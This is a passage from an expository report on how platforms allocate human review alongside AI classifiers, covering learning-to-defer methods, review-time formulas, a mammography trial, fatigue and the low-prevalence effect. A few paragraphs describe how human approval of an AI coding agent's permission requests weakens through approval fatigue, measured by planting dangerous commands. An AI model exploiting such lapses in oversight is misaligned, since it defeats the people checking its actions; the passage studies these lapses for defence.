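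In the five-band example, the shortcut puts band A first because 60 percent of its items are harmful. A platform with 100 review slots would avoid a loss of 160 by using them in band A, compared with 1,320 in band B. The shortcut does badly partly because it ignores that some errors cause larger losses than others. Ranking items by the expected loss from the classifier's decision accounts for this and puts band B first with 16 per item, followed by A with 8 and C with 5. But that ranking still puts A ahead of C, although reviewing an item in C avoids more than twice as much loss. After review, a loss of 6.4 per item remains in band A, compared with only 1.45 in band C.

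Reviewers also find some kinds of item harder than others. Suppose the classifier errs on 40 percent of blurry images and 20 percent of posts in slang. A reviewer can't make out the images much better and errs on 38 percent of them, but she knows the slang and errs on only 3 percent of those posts. Reviewing 100 blurry images prevents 2 errors, while reviewing 100 slang posts prevents 17, even though the classifier is twice as likely to be wrong about the images.

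Learning to defer is a family of methods that take the reviewer's errors into account. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces its history. Earlier methods, going back to Chow's rule, used only the classifier's confidence. In 2018 David Madras and colleagues objected that this ignores how well the human does the task, and proposed training the classifier together with the rule for handing items to the human. If reviewers have unlimited time and all errors are equally serious, the best rule is to hand over every item on which the human is more likely to be right than the classifier.

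Some of these methods don't penalise the classifier in training for mistakes on items that go to people, so it can specialise in the items it will decide itself. Alves and colleagues argue that this is unsuitable for real organisations, because the classifier ends up worst at the items it was supposed to hand over and has to decide them anyway if several reviewers are away.

Reviewers may not have time for every item they would judge better than the algorithm. Raghu and colleagues therefore gave each eye photograph a triage score, the doctors' expected error minus the algorithm's, and left the photographs with the highest scores to the algorithm. They divided the doctors' effort evenly among the rest. For example, if the algorithm takes half the photographs, the doctors can give each remaining photograph two opinions instead of one without giving more opinions in total.

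The researchers used this method to get the error rate below that of either the doctors or the algorithm alone. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40 percent of the photographs, so reviewing those could only waste doctors' time or introduce errors. Ranking photographs by the algorithm's uncertainty, measured as m(1 − m) for a predicted probability m, did better than leaving everything to the algorithm. Using separate models to predict the algorithm's errors and the doctors' errors did better still. The gains were much larger when the researchers ranked photographs by the doctors' actual error rates, which no clinic would know in advance, so the weak point of the method was predicting where doctors go wrong. The study used opinions that doctors had already given, so it couldn't show how doctors would behave if they saw only the difficult cases.

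In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) later proved that when two decision-makers must each handle a fixed share of the items, the best division ranks items by the difference between the two decision-makers' expected accuracies. This holds even if one of them is more accurate on every item, so a reviewer who always beats the classifier but has time for only a tenth of the items should get the tenth where her advantage is largest.

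Their formulas also show how much accuracy a good division can gain over a random one. Suppose a reviewer has time for 30 percent of the items, and she is ten percentage points more accurate than the classifier on exactly 30 percent of them and five points less accurate on the rest. Compared with the best division, a random one gives the classifier 70 percent of the items she is better at, which lowers overall accuracy by 2.1 points, and gives her 30 percent of the items the classifier is better at, which lowers it by another 1.05 points. The best division therefore gains about 3 points. If she were better by the same amount on every item, choosing which ones she reviews would gain nothing.

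Wu and colleagues tested the idea on several public datasets, including one that paired a human annotator with an image classifier on noisy pictures. Methods that learned which decision-maker was better at which items beat random assignment at every division of the work they tried. These methods didn't always beat the better decision-maker working alone, because a fixed share can force the weaker one to take items that the stronger one would handle better.

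### How long to spend on each item

So far, we have assumed that each review takes a fixed amount of time, but reviewers can look at an item briefly or study it closely. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) derives the best review time for a team that checks AI-written drafts. The formula also applies to a platform that releases an item unless a reviewer finds a problem.

Let π be the probability that the item contains an error and K the loss if the error escapes. A reviewer who spends r minutes on the item misses an error with probability e^(−κr), where κ measures how fast checking finds errors. With κ = 0.5, she misses 61 percent of errors after one minute, 37 percent after two and 14 percent after four. If θ is the price of a minute of her time, she should choose r to make this sum as small as possible:

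θr + Kπe^(−κr)

Another minute of checking costs θ and reduces the expected loss from an escaped error at a rate of κKπe^(−κr). The reduction is fastest at the very start, when it equals κKπ. If even that is less than θ, the reviewer shouldn't check the item at all. This gives the cutoff:

π* = θ/(κK)

Above the cutoff, she should continue until another moment of checking costs as much as it saves, which happens when θ = κKπe^(−κr). Solving for r gives the logarithmic rule:

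r* = (1/κ) ln(κKπ/θ)

The table shows the results for K = 100 and κ = 0.5.

| Risk π | Minutes if θ = 1 | Chance that an error escapes | Minutes if θ = 2 | Chance that an error escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| 5% | 1.8 | 2% | 0.4 | 4% |
| 10% | 3.2 | 2% | 1.8 | 4% |
| 20% | 4.6 | 2% | 3.2 | 4% |
| 40% | 6.0 | 2% | 4.6 | 4% |

Each doubling of the risk adds 1.4 minutes, so an item with eight times the risk gets about three times as much time. If a minute of review must achieve twice as much to be justified, every item that still gets a check gets 1.4 fewer minutes, and the cutoff rises from 2 to 4 percent.

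After the check, the chance that an error escapes is the same for every item above the cutoff. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that this is a special case of Koopman's theory of search from the 1940s and 1950s, in which a searcher should leave the same chance of a miss in every place she searches. If an upstream improvement reduces the share of items with errors but the risk stays above the cutoff, reviewers who follow the rule finish sooner but let through just as many errors per item. Fewer errors escape only once the risk falls below the cutoff, or if checking gets faster.

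With a fixed amount of time, θ is again the shadow price, and the platform raises it until the review times add up to the time available. For four items with risks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent, the review times total 15.6 minutes at θ = 1 and 10.1 minutes at θ = 2. If only 10.1 minutes are available, θ is 2 and the expected loss from escaped errors is 16. Dividing the same time equally among the four items would leave an expected loss of about 21.

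A reviewer who finds errors faster should check more items, since the cutoff falls as κ rises. Whether she should spend more or less time on an item depends on its risk. If κ doubles from 0.5 to 1 while θ stays at 1, the best time for an item with a 3 percent risk rises from 0.8 to 1.1 minutes, because checking it was barely worthwhile before. For an item with a 20 percent risk, the best time falls from 4.6 to 3 minutes. If some errors are impossible to find, the platform should check fewer items. For example, the cutoff rises from 2 to 2.5 percent if one error in five is impossible to find.

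Overestimating a risk adds less to the expected loss than underestimating it by the same factor. By Lijo's calculation, in the symbols used here, a reviewer who believes the risk is m times smaller than it is adds (θ/κ)(m − 1 − ln m) to the expected loss, provided that she still checks the item. For θ = 1 and κ = 0.5, an estimate ten times too small adds 13.4, while one ten times too large adds 2.8. If the platform has a fixed number of hours and gets every risk wrong by the same factor, the review times don't change, because the shadow price adjusts by that factor too. But the platform would still misjudge how many reviewers to hire.

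The formula assumes there are no false alarms, so it fits bands C, D and E, which the platform releases by default, better than A and B, where review is useful mainly for freeing harmless items. It also assumes that the chance of missing an error shrinks by the same proportion every minute. Lijo tried detection curves with other shapes and found that the logarithmic rule no longer held. Bartolucci and Vivo also let θ rise with the backlog, which matters once a queue builds up.

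The formula describes what reviewers should do, which may well differ from what they actually do. Lijo ran a small experiment in which an AI model checked the figures in briefs drafted by AI. When the model was told the true error rate, it checked more figures as the rate rose, but it tended to check either all or none of them instead of adjusting gradually. When it was told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief and missed an error in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. The experiment used AI reviewers with explicit costs in their prompt, so we can't conclude from it how people would divide their time.

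Reviewers can also save time by checking only part of an item. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) divides the assessment of scientific papers into ten aspects. A language model assessed all ten, and a selection rule decided which ones also needed a human assessment. Across about 3,400 conference submissions, this method predicted the final review score about as well as full human review did, with 20 to 30 percent of the human input. In the paper's linear model, as with whole items, human assessment is most valuable for aspects that strongly affect the final score and remain uncertain after the AI's assessment. Because the study treats the human assessments as correct, it can't show what happens when reviewers misjudge the aspects they check.

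### When a quick look is worth nothing

In Bartolucci and Vivo's formula, the first seconds of a check are the most productive. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (1984) that the opposite can be true. Under certain conditions, the value of information starts out flat, so a very small amount is worth practically nothing. If information costs anything, someone should then buy a reasonable amount or none.

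The two results differ because they describe different kinds of checking. In the formula, a reviewer either finds definite proof of an error or finds nothing. She rarely finds proof in a short look, but when she does, the decision changes. Radner and Stiglitz's result fits a reviewer who gradually forms an impression. After a few seconds she may find a post slightly more suspicious, but not enough to overturn the default decision.

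The five-band example shows how accurate a reviewer's impression must be before it is worth following. Suppose she is equally likely to err on harmful and harmless items. In band C, following her verdict leaves an expected loss of 24 times her error rate, and releasing everything leaves a loss of 5, so her verdict is worth following only if she errs on fewer than 21 percent of items. In band B, the two losses are 36 times her error rate and 16, so she can err on up to 44 percent. Blocking and releasing are about equally bad in band B, so even weak evidence can change the decision.

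Suppose the reviewer errs on 22 percent of items after one minute and on 7 percent after two and a half. In band C, a one-minute review is worth nothing, and it does slight harm if her verdict is binding. A two-and-a-half-minute review is worth 3.3. If she has 600 minutes for the band's 600 items, spending one minute on each would achieve nothing, while spending two and a half minutes on each of 240 would avoid a loss of about 800. In band B, the one-minute review is worth 8.1 and the longer one 13.5, so the first minute adds more than the next minute and a half.

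Which account fits better depends on what reviewers are looking for. A wrong figure in a table or a banned word in a long post is conclusive once a reviewer spots it, so many short checks can make sense. Deciding whether a remark is a threat or a joke usually means reading the conversation around it, and reading only part of that conversation may not help the reviewer decide. Before a platform cuts the time per item to review more items, it should measure how accuracy changes with review time. Otherwise, it could end up with thousands of reviews that don't improve any decisions.

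### One reader or two

In breast screening, more review time usually means a second reader. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI risk score could be used to decide who needs one. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in equal proportions to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and excluded 19 of them from the analysis, according to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). In the AI group, only the examinations with the highest risk score got a second reader. The software also marked suspicious findings on the images for the radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases*.

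ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier analyses of the trial found a 44 percent drop in radiologists' reading workload and a 29 percent rise in cancer detection. Replacing every double reading with a single one would halve the number of readings. A 44 percent cut would result if about 12 percent of examinations still got two readers.

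Some cancers found at screening might never have caused trouble, so finding more isn't necessarily an improvement. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which Gommers and colleagues define as primary breast cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed between two rounds or within two years of the last scheduled round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, or roughly 82 cancers against 93 in groups of about 53,000 women each.

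The researchers concluded that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning no worse than double reading by more than a margin they had set in advance. This is a weaker claim than that it prevents interval cancers. With totals this small, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 11 cases. The gain in sensitivity, with no loss of specificity, also favors AI-supported screening. In women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are harder to read, sensitivity rose from 60 to 71.1 percent, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

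MASAI is the strongest evidence in this section because it followed real patients and radiologists and counted cancers that screening had missed. It shows that a clinic can stop giving most women a second reading without missing noticeably more cancers, if it also gives radiologists the software's support. The trial can't separate the effect of allocating readings by score from the effect of marking suspicious findings. Isolating the effect of allocation would require another group in which radiologists saw the same marks and did the same number of second readings, but for randomly chosen women. Gommers and colleagues conclude that clinics may consider adopting the AI-supported procedure as a whole.

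### Which reviewer gets which item

Reviewers differ in what they are good at, and each has only so many hours. Giving every item to whoever is best at it can use up the best reviewer's time on items that others could have handled. Suppose that a senior and a junior fraud analyst each have time for one more alert. These are their chances of getting each alert right:

| | Senior analyst | Junior analyst |
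|---|---|---|
| Alert 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Alert 2 | 90% | 60% |

If alert 1 arrives first and goes to the senior analyst, the junior analyst has to take alert 2, and together they can expect to get 1.55 of the two alerts right. If they swap, they can expect to get 1.8 right. The senior analyst is better at both, but her lead is much larger on alert 2.

Setting a separate shadow price for each analyst gives the right assignment here. Suppose the senior analyst's time has a price of 0.2 per alert and the junior's has a price of zero. On alert 1, the senior analyst's chance of success minus her price is 0.75, which is less than the junior's 0.9, so the junior takes it. On alert 2, the senior analyst's result is 0.7, which is more than the junior's 0.6, so she takes it. Any price between 0.05 and 0.3 would lead to the same assignment. Wu and colleagues prove that when each decision-maker has a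 fixed share of the work, the best assignment always gives each item to whoever has the highest expected accuracy after subtracting that person's price. An organisation can also use the prices to decide whom to hire, because they show which kind of reviewer is scarcest.

Alves and colleagues built a system called DeCCaF that makes such assignments under individual daily limits. A classifier estimates the probability that an application to open a bank account is fraudulent, and a second model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge that application correctly. A solver then takes a batch of applications, such as a day's work, and looks for the assignment with the best expected result within those limits.

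The second model makes the system practical. Some earlier methods need every analyst's opinion on every training case, which few organisations have. DeCCaF needs only one opinion per case because it trains a single model for the whole team, with the analyst's identity as an input. Data from one analyst can then help predict the others' opinions. The solver applies the limits only when it assigns cases, so an organisation can change them from day to day without retraining.

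The researchers tested DeCCaF on a public set of a million synthetic applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1 percent were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided the alerts about equally among nine simulated analysts and a classifier. The researchers set the alert model to flag either 5 or 15 percent of legitimate applications and tried three costs for a false alarm, with the cost of a missed fraud fixed at 1. They ran 25 variations of each of the six combinations. The table shows the average cost of errors per 100 alerts.

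| Legitimate applications flagged | Cost of a false alarm | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.011 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.011 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

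The one-vs-all method trains a separate model for each analyst and gives each alert to the analyst with the highest predicted accuracy, or to the next best if that analyst is full, so it makes the mistake from the two-analyst example. Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 percent on average, which is close to the average gap between the last two columns. The two methods differ in how they predict analysts' errors as well as how they assign alerts, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the solver.

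In the first row, DeCCaF beat random assignment in 56 percent of the variations and one-vs-all in 52 percent, which is no better than chance would explain. With the lowest cost of a false alarm, the models of the analysts' accuracy had AUCs below 0.5, so they ranked the analysts' correct and incorrect decisions slightly worse than chance. One-vs-all also did worse than random assignment in two of the six rows. An organisation with a poor model of its reviewers' errors may be better off assigning items at random.

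The analysts were simulated, which limits what the results show about real teams. The researchers generated each analyst's errors from a formula based on the features of the application and the alert model's score, which gave DeCCaF a stable pattern to find. They also ensured that every analyst did better on average than rejecting all alerts. Real analysts may err less predictably, and they tire and learn. The 8.4 percent saving shows that the method can work when reviewers have consistent strengths, but not how much real reviewers' strengths differ.

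Wu and colleagues' method learns who is good at what during the work. It keeps a running count for each decision-maker that rises when that person gets more than the agreed share of items and falls when others take a turn. The count serves as an estimate of the shadow price, so someone who has had too much work recently gets another item only if her advantage on it is large. In a test with two classifiers on medical images, each taking half the work, the error rate was about 23 percent, compared with 16 percent for an idealised version that knew the test results in advance and had no limits on workload. Most of this gap arose because the method had to learn as it went. The method assumes that the correct answer becomes known right after each decision, but a bank may not discover a fraud for months, and a platform may never find out whether it was right to leave a post up.

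Both methods can also distort how an organisation judges its staff. If the best analyst gets the hardest cases, she may have a higher error rate than a colleague who gets the easy ones. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, so that the organisation can compare their accuracy on the same mix of work and update the model when their performance changes.

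## Measure how accurate reviewers are under the planned load

Until now, the reviewer in the five-band example has had a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, whichever bands she reviewed and however long she worked. A platform would usually get such figures from a test, for instance by giving each reviewer 200 posts with known answers, half of them harmful. The real queue has a much smaller share of harmful posts. If the platform escalates only band B, the queue is 300 items a day, and 20 percent of them are harmful. Adding band C lowers the harmful share to 10 percent. With bands B, C and D, the share is 4.3 percent and the queue is 2,900 items a day.

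Reviewers' accuracy on a test can differ greatly from their accuracy at work. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, about 15 percent of which showed cancer. They detected 84 percent of the cancers but flagged 36 percent of the healthy cases. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) reported false-alarm rates of 3.5 to 4.7 percent in routine English screening, where about one woman in a hundred has cancer.

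Part of this gap exists because the test counted "probably benign" findings as positive. Without them, the test's false-alarm rate would have been 16 percent, still several times the English figure. The radiologists also worked in different countries under different guidelines, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the test itself. But a platform that used a false-alarm rate from such a test in its calculations could badly misjudge the value of its reviews.

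### Fatigue

During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. Psychologists call this kind of decline a vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth reproduced it by having Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. Findings like these led to rules that give airport baggage screeners a break every 20 to 30 minutes.

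Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, looked for the same decline among professionals at work. Their trial covered 46 English screening centres and 1.19 million women. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms, normally going through a batch in the same order, so any tiredness would affect both of them on the same women. In a random half of the batches, the two readers worked in opposite orders, so that one would be fresher for the women at either end. This should have increased detection if tired readers miss more cancers, but screening found cancer in 0.88 percent of women when the orders differed and 0.87 percent when they were the same. The readers disagreed on 3.43 percent of women when the orders differed and 3.48 percent when they were the same.

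The typical batch had only 35 cases, so it may have ended before anyone got tired. In the 2024 reanalysis, the researchers used the time of each decision to join batches that a reader had examined without a break of at least 20 minutes, which let them follow readers through up to 200 cases in a row. The number of cancers found per 1,000 women did not change significantly. The share of women whom a reader wanted to recall for further tests fell from 4.66 percent at the start to 3.24 percent at the 200th case, so readers raised fewer false alarms. The average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

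These data don't rule out a moderate decline in detection. For every five extra cases, the odds of finding a cancer fell by an estimated 0.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 0.6 percent fall to a 0.08 percent rise. Compounded over 100 cases, the estimated fall is about 4 percent. Over 200 cases, the interval runs from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of 3 percent.

*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021), a Norwegian study of 2.9 million readings, did find a decline. According to the summary by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, readers found 5 percent fewer cancers and raised 19 percent fewer false alarms by the hundredth case than in the first ten. The English estimate for the same range of cases is nearly identical, so the two studies conflict much less than their conclusions suggest.

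Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that readers become more reluctant to recall women as a session goes on and stop searching each image sooner. A reader who begins by recalling women with only minimal signs of cancer can become stricter without missing many cancers, but a reader who is already strict is more likely to miss cancers by becoming stricter still. If the same thing happens to content moderators, a long session would lower both their detection and false-alarm rates, and a single accuracy figure might not show the change.

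The readers in both countries were experts who worked at their own pace, and the English readers could also decide when to take a break. In one field study, airport baggage screeners did equally well whether they worked for their usual 20 minutes or for up to an hour with breaks when they wanted them, but their detection declined over time when bags arrived quickly. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* reports that readers' overall accuracy tended to worsen when a batch contained more than 50 scans, each with more images to examine than a mammogram. A platform that sets its moderators an hourly quota of posts is more like the busy airport than the screening centre.

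People who review as an interruption to other work may do much worse. Anthropic's study with paid testers planted one dangerous command in each coding session. Testers refused about 17 percent of the planted commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop may have occurred because testers who click quickly reached 50 prompts more often than careful ones, which would make the later group do worse even if nobody's attention faded.

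### A simulated fatigue curve

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system called FALCON that takes fatigue into account when it decides whether a person or a classifier should handle an item. Its reviewers warm up, reach a peak and then decline along an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve. If a reviewer has handled n items in a session of L items, her accuracy w is:

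w = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀)(n / aL)², up to the peak at n = aL

w = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(n − bL))), after the peak

Here w₀ is the accuracy at the start, w_peak the highest and w_base the lowest. Accuracy peaks after a fraction a of the session and has fallen halfway from w_peak to w_base at a fraction b, and k sets how steep the decline is. One of the paper's example curves has w₀ = 0.9, w_peak = 1, w_base = 0.7, a = 0.05, b = 0.375 and k = 0.1. In a session of 200 items, a reviewer who follows this curve starts at 90 percent accuracy and reaches 100 percent at the tenth item. Her accuracy is 98 percent at the 50th item, 85 percent at the 75th and 72 percent at the 100th.

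FALCON decides whether the person or the classifier gets the next item based on the item and how many items the person has handled so far. Training penalizes it if the person's share of the work leaves a set range. Zhang and colleagues compared it with four other methods of learning to defer, all of which assume that human accuracy stays constant. The table shows each method's accuracy on everyday photographs in 100 classes, averaged as the classifier's share of the work goes from nothing to everything. Each method had trained on the fatigue pattern it would face.

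| Simulated reviewer | FALCON | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays high | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| Normal fatigue | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Rapid fatigue | 72.4% | 67.4% |

With a mixture of fatigue patterns, FALCON beat the best of the other methods by 0.9 to 3 points on four sets of images.

All the human errors in these experiments are simulated. The program that generated them used the same count of items that FALCON receives as an input, so FALCON had exactly the information it needed, unlike the other methods. Zhang and colleagues also ran what they call a real-world test on images of colon tissue, but no radiologist read the images for it. They instead applied a published decline in radiologists' performance, from 78 to 66 percent over 100 mammograms.

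The simulated reviewer also tires differently from the English readers. She becomes more likely to choose a wrong answer of any kind, which in a triage system would mean missing more harmful items and raising more false alarms. The English readers raised fewer false alarms as they went on. The benchmark shows that a system can benefit from using a reviewer's fatigue curve if she has one, but a platform has to measure its own reviewers to learn the curve's shape.

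### Rare targets

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This is called the low-prevalence effect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that searchers also look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

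Higher miss rates could mean that people get worse at telling targets from other things, or that they demand stronger evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates the two by using detection and false-alarm rates together. Suppose each post gives a reviewer an impression of how harmful it is, and she flags the post if that impression exceeds a threshold. Suppose also that her impressions follow one bell curve for harmless posts and another, equally wide, for harmful ones. If her detection rate is 90 percent and her false-alarm rate is 5 percent, the centres of the curves are 2.9 standard deviations apart. If she then raises her threshold by half a standard deviation, her detection rate falls to 78 percent and her false-alarm rate to 1.6 percent, even though she can tell harmful posts from harmless ones as well as before.

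Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that the threshold was much higher when targets were rare, with a standardised effect of 1.8, but found no reliable change in the ability to distinguish targets. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign that less striking results went unpublished, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data.

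Most of these experiments compared a prevalence of around 50 percent with one of 2 to 5 percent, and few low-prevalence conditions were above 10 percent. The results are therefore most relevant to a queue like B, C and D, where 4.3 percent of items are harmful. They provide little evidence about the drop in prevalence from 20 to 10 percent when the platform adds band C. Larger differences in prevalence went with larger shifts, so we would expect that drop to cause some shift, but probably a smaller one.

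*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments in which trained radiologists and airport screeners also showed the effect, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. But one experiment with medical images, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, found no increase in misses at low prevalence, even among novices. Its authors suggest that the task may have been too easy.

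The effect also depends on whether people get feedback. Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, the threshold rose more when people were told after every image whether they had been right. Hearing "correct, nothing there" again and again may teach people to expect nothing. This finding is tentative, because it was one of only two significant results among 24 tests, and chance alone would produce about one. However, it fits separate experiments on spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells, in which the effect disappeared without feedback. Moderators rarely hear whether a decision was right, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate how much moderators miss.

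People who classify things may shift in the opposite direction. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, people sorted items one at a time without feedback, and when one category became rarer, they began to include items they would previously have left out. Moderators do a similar task when they decide whether a remark is abusive. If abusive remarks become rare in their queue, they might start to flag milder ones, which would raise their false-alarm rate. A platform can't safely predict from the search experiments alone which way its reviewers will shift.

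Efforts to reduce misses have had limited success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments by Wolfe's group that included having people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only method that increased the number of rare targets found was inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into the normal work. It also increased false alarms.

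### What reviewers know about the classifier's view

A platform can show reviewers the classifier's score for an item, tell them only that the classifier was unsure, or tell them nothing. If reviewers know that the queue contains only items the classifier left to them, telling them it was unsure about a particular item adds no information. But a score distinguishes a band B item from a band D item, so a reviewer can use it to adjust how much evidence she needs.

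Signal detection theory shows how she should adjust. Take the same reviewer, with the two curves 2.9 standard deviations apart, and the costs of 100 for releasing a harmful item and 20 for blocking a harmless one. If she knows an item's band and sets her threshold to keep the expected loss as low as possible, she gets these rates:

| Band | Share harmful | Best detection rate | Best false-alarm rate |
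|---|---|---|---|
| B | 20% | 94% | 8% |
| C | 5% | 84% | 3% |
| D | 1.8% | 74% | 1% |

In band D, she should let about a quarter of the harmful items through, because catching more would mean blocking too many harmless ones. The higher threshold cuts that band's expected loss after review from 1.16 to 0.69 per item. Some of the low-prevalence effect may therefore be a sensible response to rare targets. It becomes a problem when reviewers treat a miss as no worse than a false alarm, although the platform considers a miss five times as bad.

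Reviewers may also copy the classifier, and this may not show in their overall accuracy. Suppose a platform plants 100 harmful posts in the queue. The classifier gave 70 of them high scores, so the platform would block them by default, and it gave the other 30 low scores. Without seeing the scores, a reviewer catches 63 of the first group and 27 of the second. When she sees them, she catches 69 and 18. Her detection rate has only fallen from 90 to 87 percent, but she now catches a third fewer of the posts that would otherwise have stayed up. The platform can test for this by showing her the score for a random half of the items, then comparing her results with and without the score on items the classifier got wrong.

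English breast screening offers a rough comparison, with a human colleague in place of the classifier. In 16 of the 46 centres in the trial by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, the software hid the first reader's decision from the second. In the others, the second reader could look it up. Both groups of centres found cancer in 0.88 percent of women, and the recall rates were 4.23 percent with the decision hidden and 4.12 percent with it available. This is weak evidence that seeing a colleague's view does no harm. The researchers did not randomly assign centres to the two systems, and further readers settled disagreements before the final decision, which could have corrected some of the errors that seeing the first decision caused.

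### What approval rates leave out

Companies often know how frequently people accept or overrule an automated system, because the software records it. As we saw, users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this kind of work leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

When dangerous requests are rare, the approval rate hardly depends on how many of them users catch. Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous and users refuse 3 percent of the harmless ones, perhaps because they prefer another approach. They would approve 97.0 percent of all requests if they missed every dangerous one, and 96.9 percent if they caught them all.

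Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 percent of Claude's plans, so they evidently don't approve everything they see. But a plan contains much more to disagree with than a routine command, so even perfectly attentive users would reject plans more often. The settings users choose are somewhat more informative. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, which leaves users no requests to review.

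The same problem arises when doctors override computer warnings about drug interactions. If they dismiss 95 percent of the warnings, they may be ignoring them, or those warnings may be irrelevant to the patient. To tell the difference, someone has to check a sample of the dismissed warnings against the patients' records. Anthropic's study used planted commands to make the same distinction for permission requests.

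### How to measure accuracy in the real queue

The most direct method is to seed the queue with items whose correct answers the platform already knows. Airports routinely add simulated threats to X-ray images for this purpose. Reviewers shouldn't be able to recognise the seeds, and the software must prevent verdicts on seeds from affecting real posts. The seeds should also be as difficult as the real items in each band. If a platform uses only harmful posts that reviewers caught in the past, it leaves out the kind they miss, and its estimate of the detection rate will be too high.

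With 100 harmful seeds, a measured detection rate of 90 percent has a margin of error of about six points either way. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing that the rate is 90 percent under one load and 80 percent under another, a platform needs about 200 harmful seeds at each load. Adding all 200 to the queue of bands B, C and D in one day would raise the share of harmful items from 4.3 to 10.5 percent, so the platform would be measuring how reviewers perform in a queue unlike the usual one. Adding 20 a day for ten days would raise the share only to 5 percent.

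Seeds may improve the reviewers' work as well as measure it, since they make harmful items less rare, but the evidence for this is mixed at best. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting such catch trials did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. To measure ordinary performance, the platform should wait until the measurement period ends before telling reviewers how they did on the seeds, because immediate feedback can shift their thresholds.

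A second method is to have another reviewer judge some of the same items without seeing the first verdict. This quickly shows how often the first reviewer's flags are wrong. In the queue of bands B, C and D, a reviewer with the usual error rates flags about 252 items a day, of which 139 are harmless. Finding misses this way is slow, because only about 13 of the roughly 2,650 items she clears are harmful. A second reviewer who checked 200 of the cleared items at random would find about one miss on average.

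If two people review the whole queue separately, the platform can estimate the first reviewer's detection rate as the share of the harmful items found by the second reviewer that the first also found. For example, if the second finds 105 harmful items and the first finds 95 of those, the estimate is 90 percent. This assumes that an item one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other. If 100 of 126 harmful items are obvious and nobody recognises the other 26, both reviewers will find the same 100, and the estimate will be 100 percent when the true rate is 79 percent. Seeds with independently confirmed answers, such as accounts that later turned out to belong to fraudsters, can reveal harmful items that both reviewers miss.

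Neither method shows what causes a change in accuracy. If reviewers do worse late in the day, they may be tired, or the difficult posts may arrive in the evening. Reviewers who choose to work long sessions may also differ from those who don't. The platform therefore has to vary the load at random. It can shuffle the queue so that a post's position is unrelated to its content, and assign each reviewer to short sessions on some days and long ones on others. On separate randomly chosen days, it can include or leave out band D. Comparing each reviewer's accuracy across days then separates the effect of long sessions from the effect of rare targets.

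Two session lengths and two kinds of queue make four combinations, so 200 harmful seeds for each makes 800 in total. At 20 a day, that takes 40 working days, or longer if a few reviewers account for most of the misses. The software should also record what reviewers actually did, because they may not follow the plan. In the English trial, about 13 percent of the women in the group with opposite reading orders did not have their mammograms read as planned, mostly because readers departed from the intended order.

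## Find where more escalation makes outcomes worse

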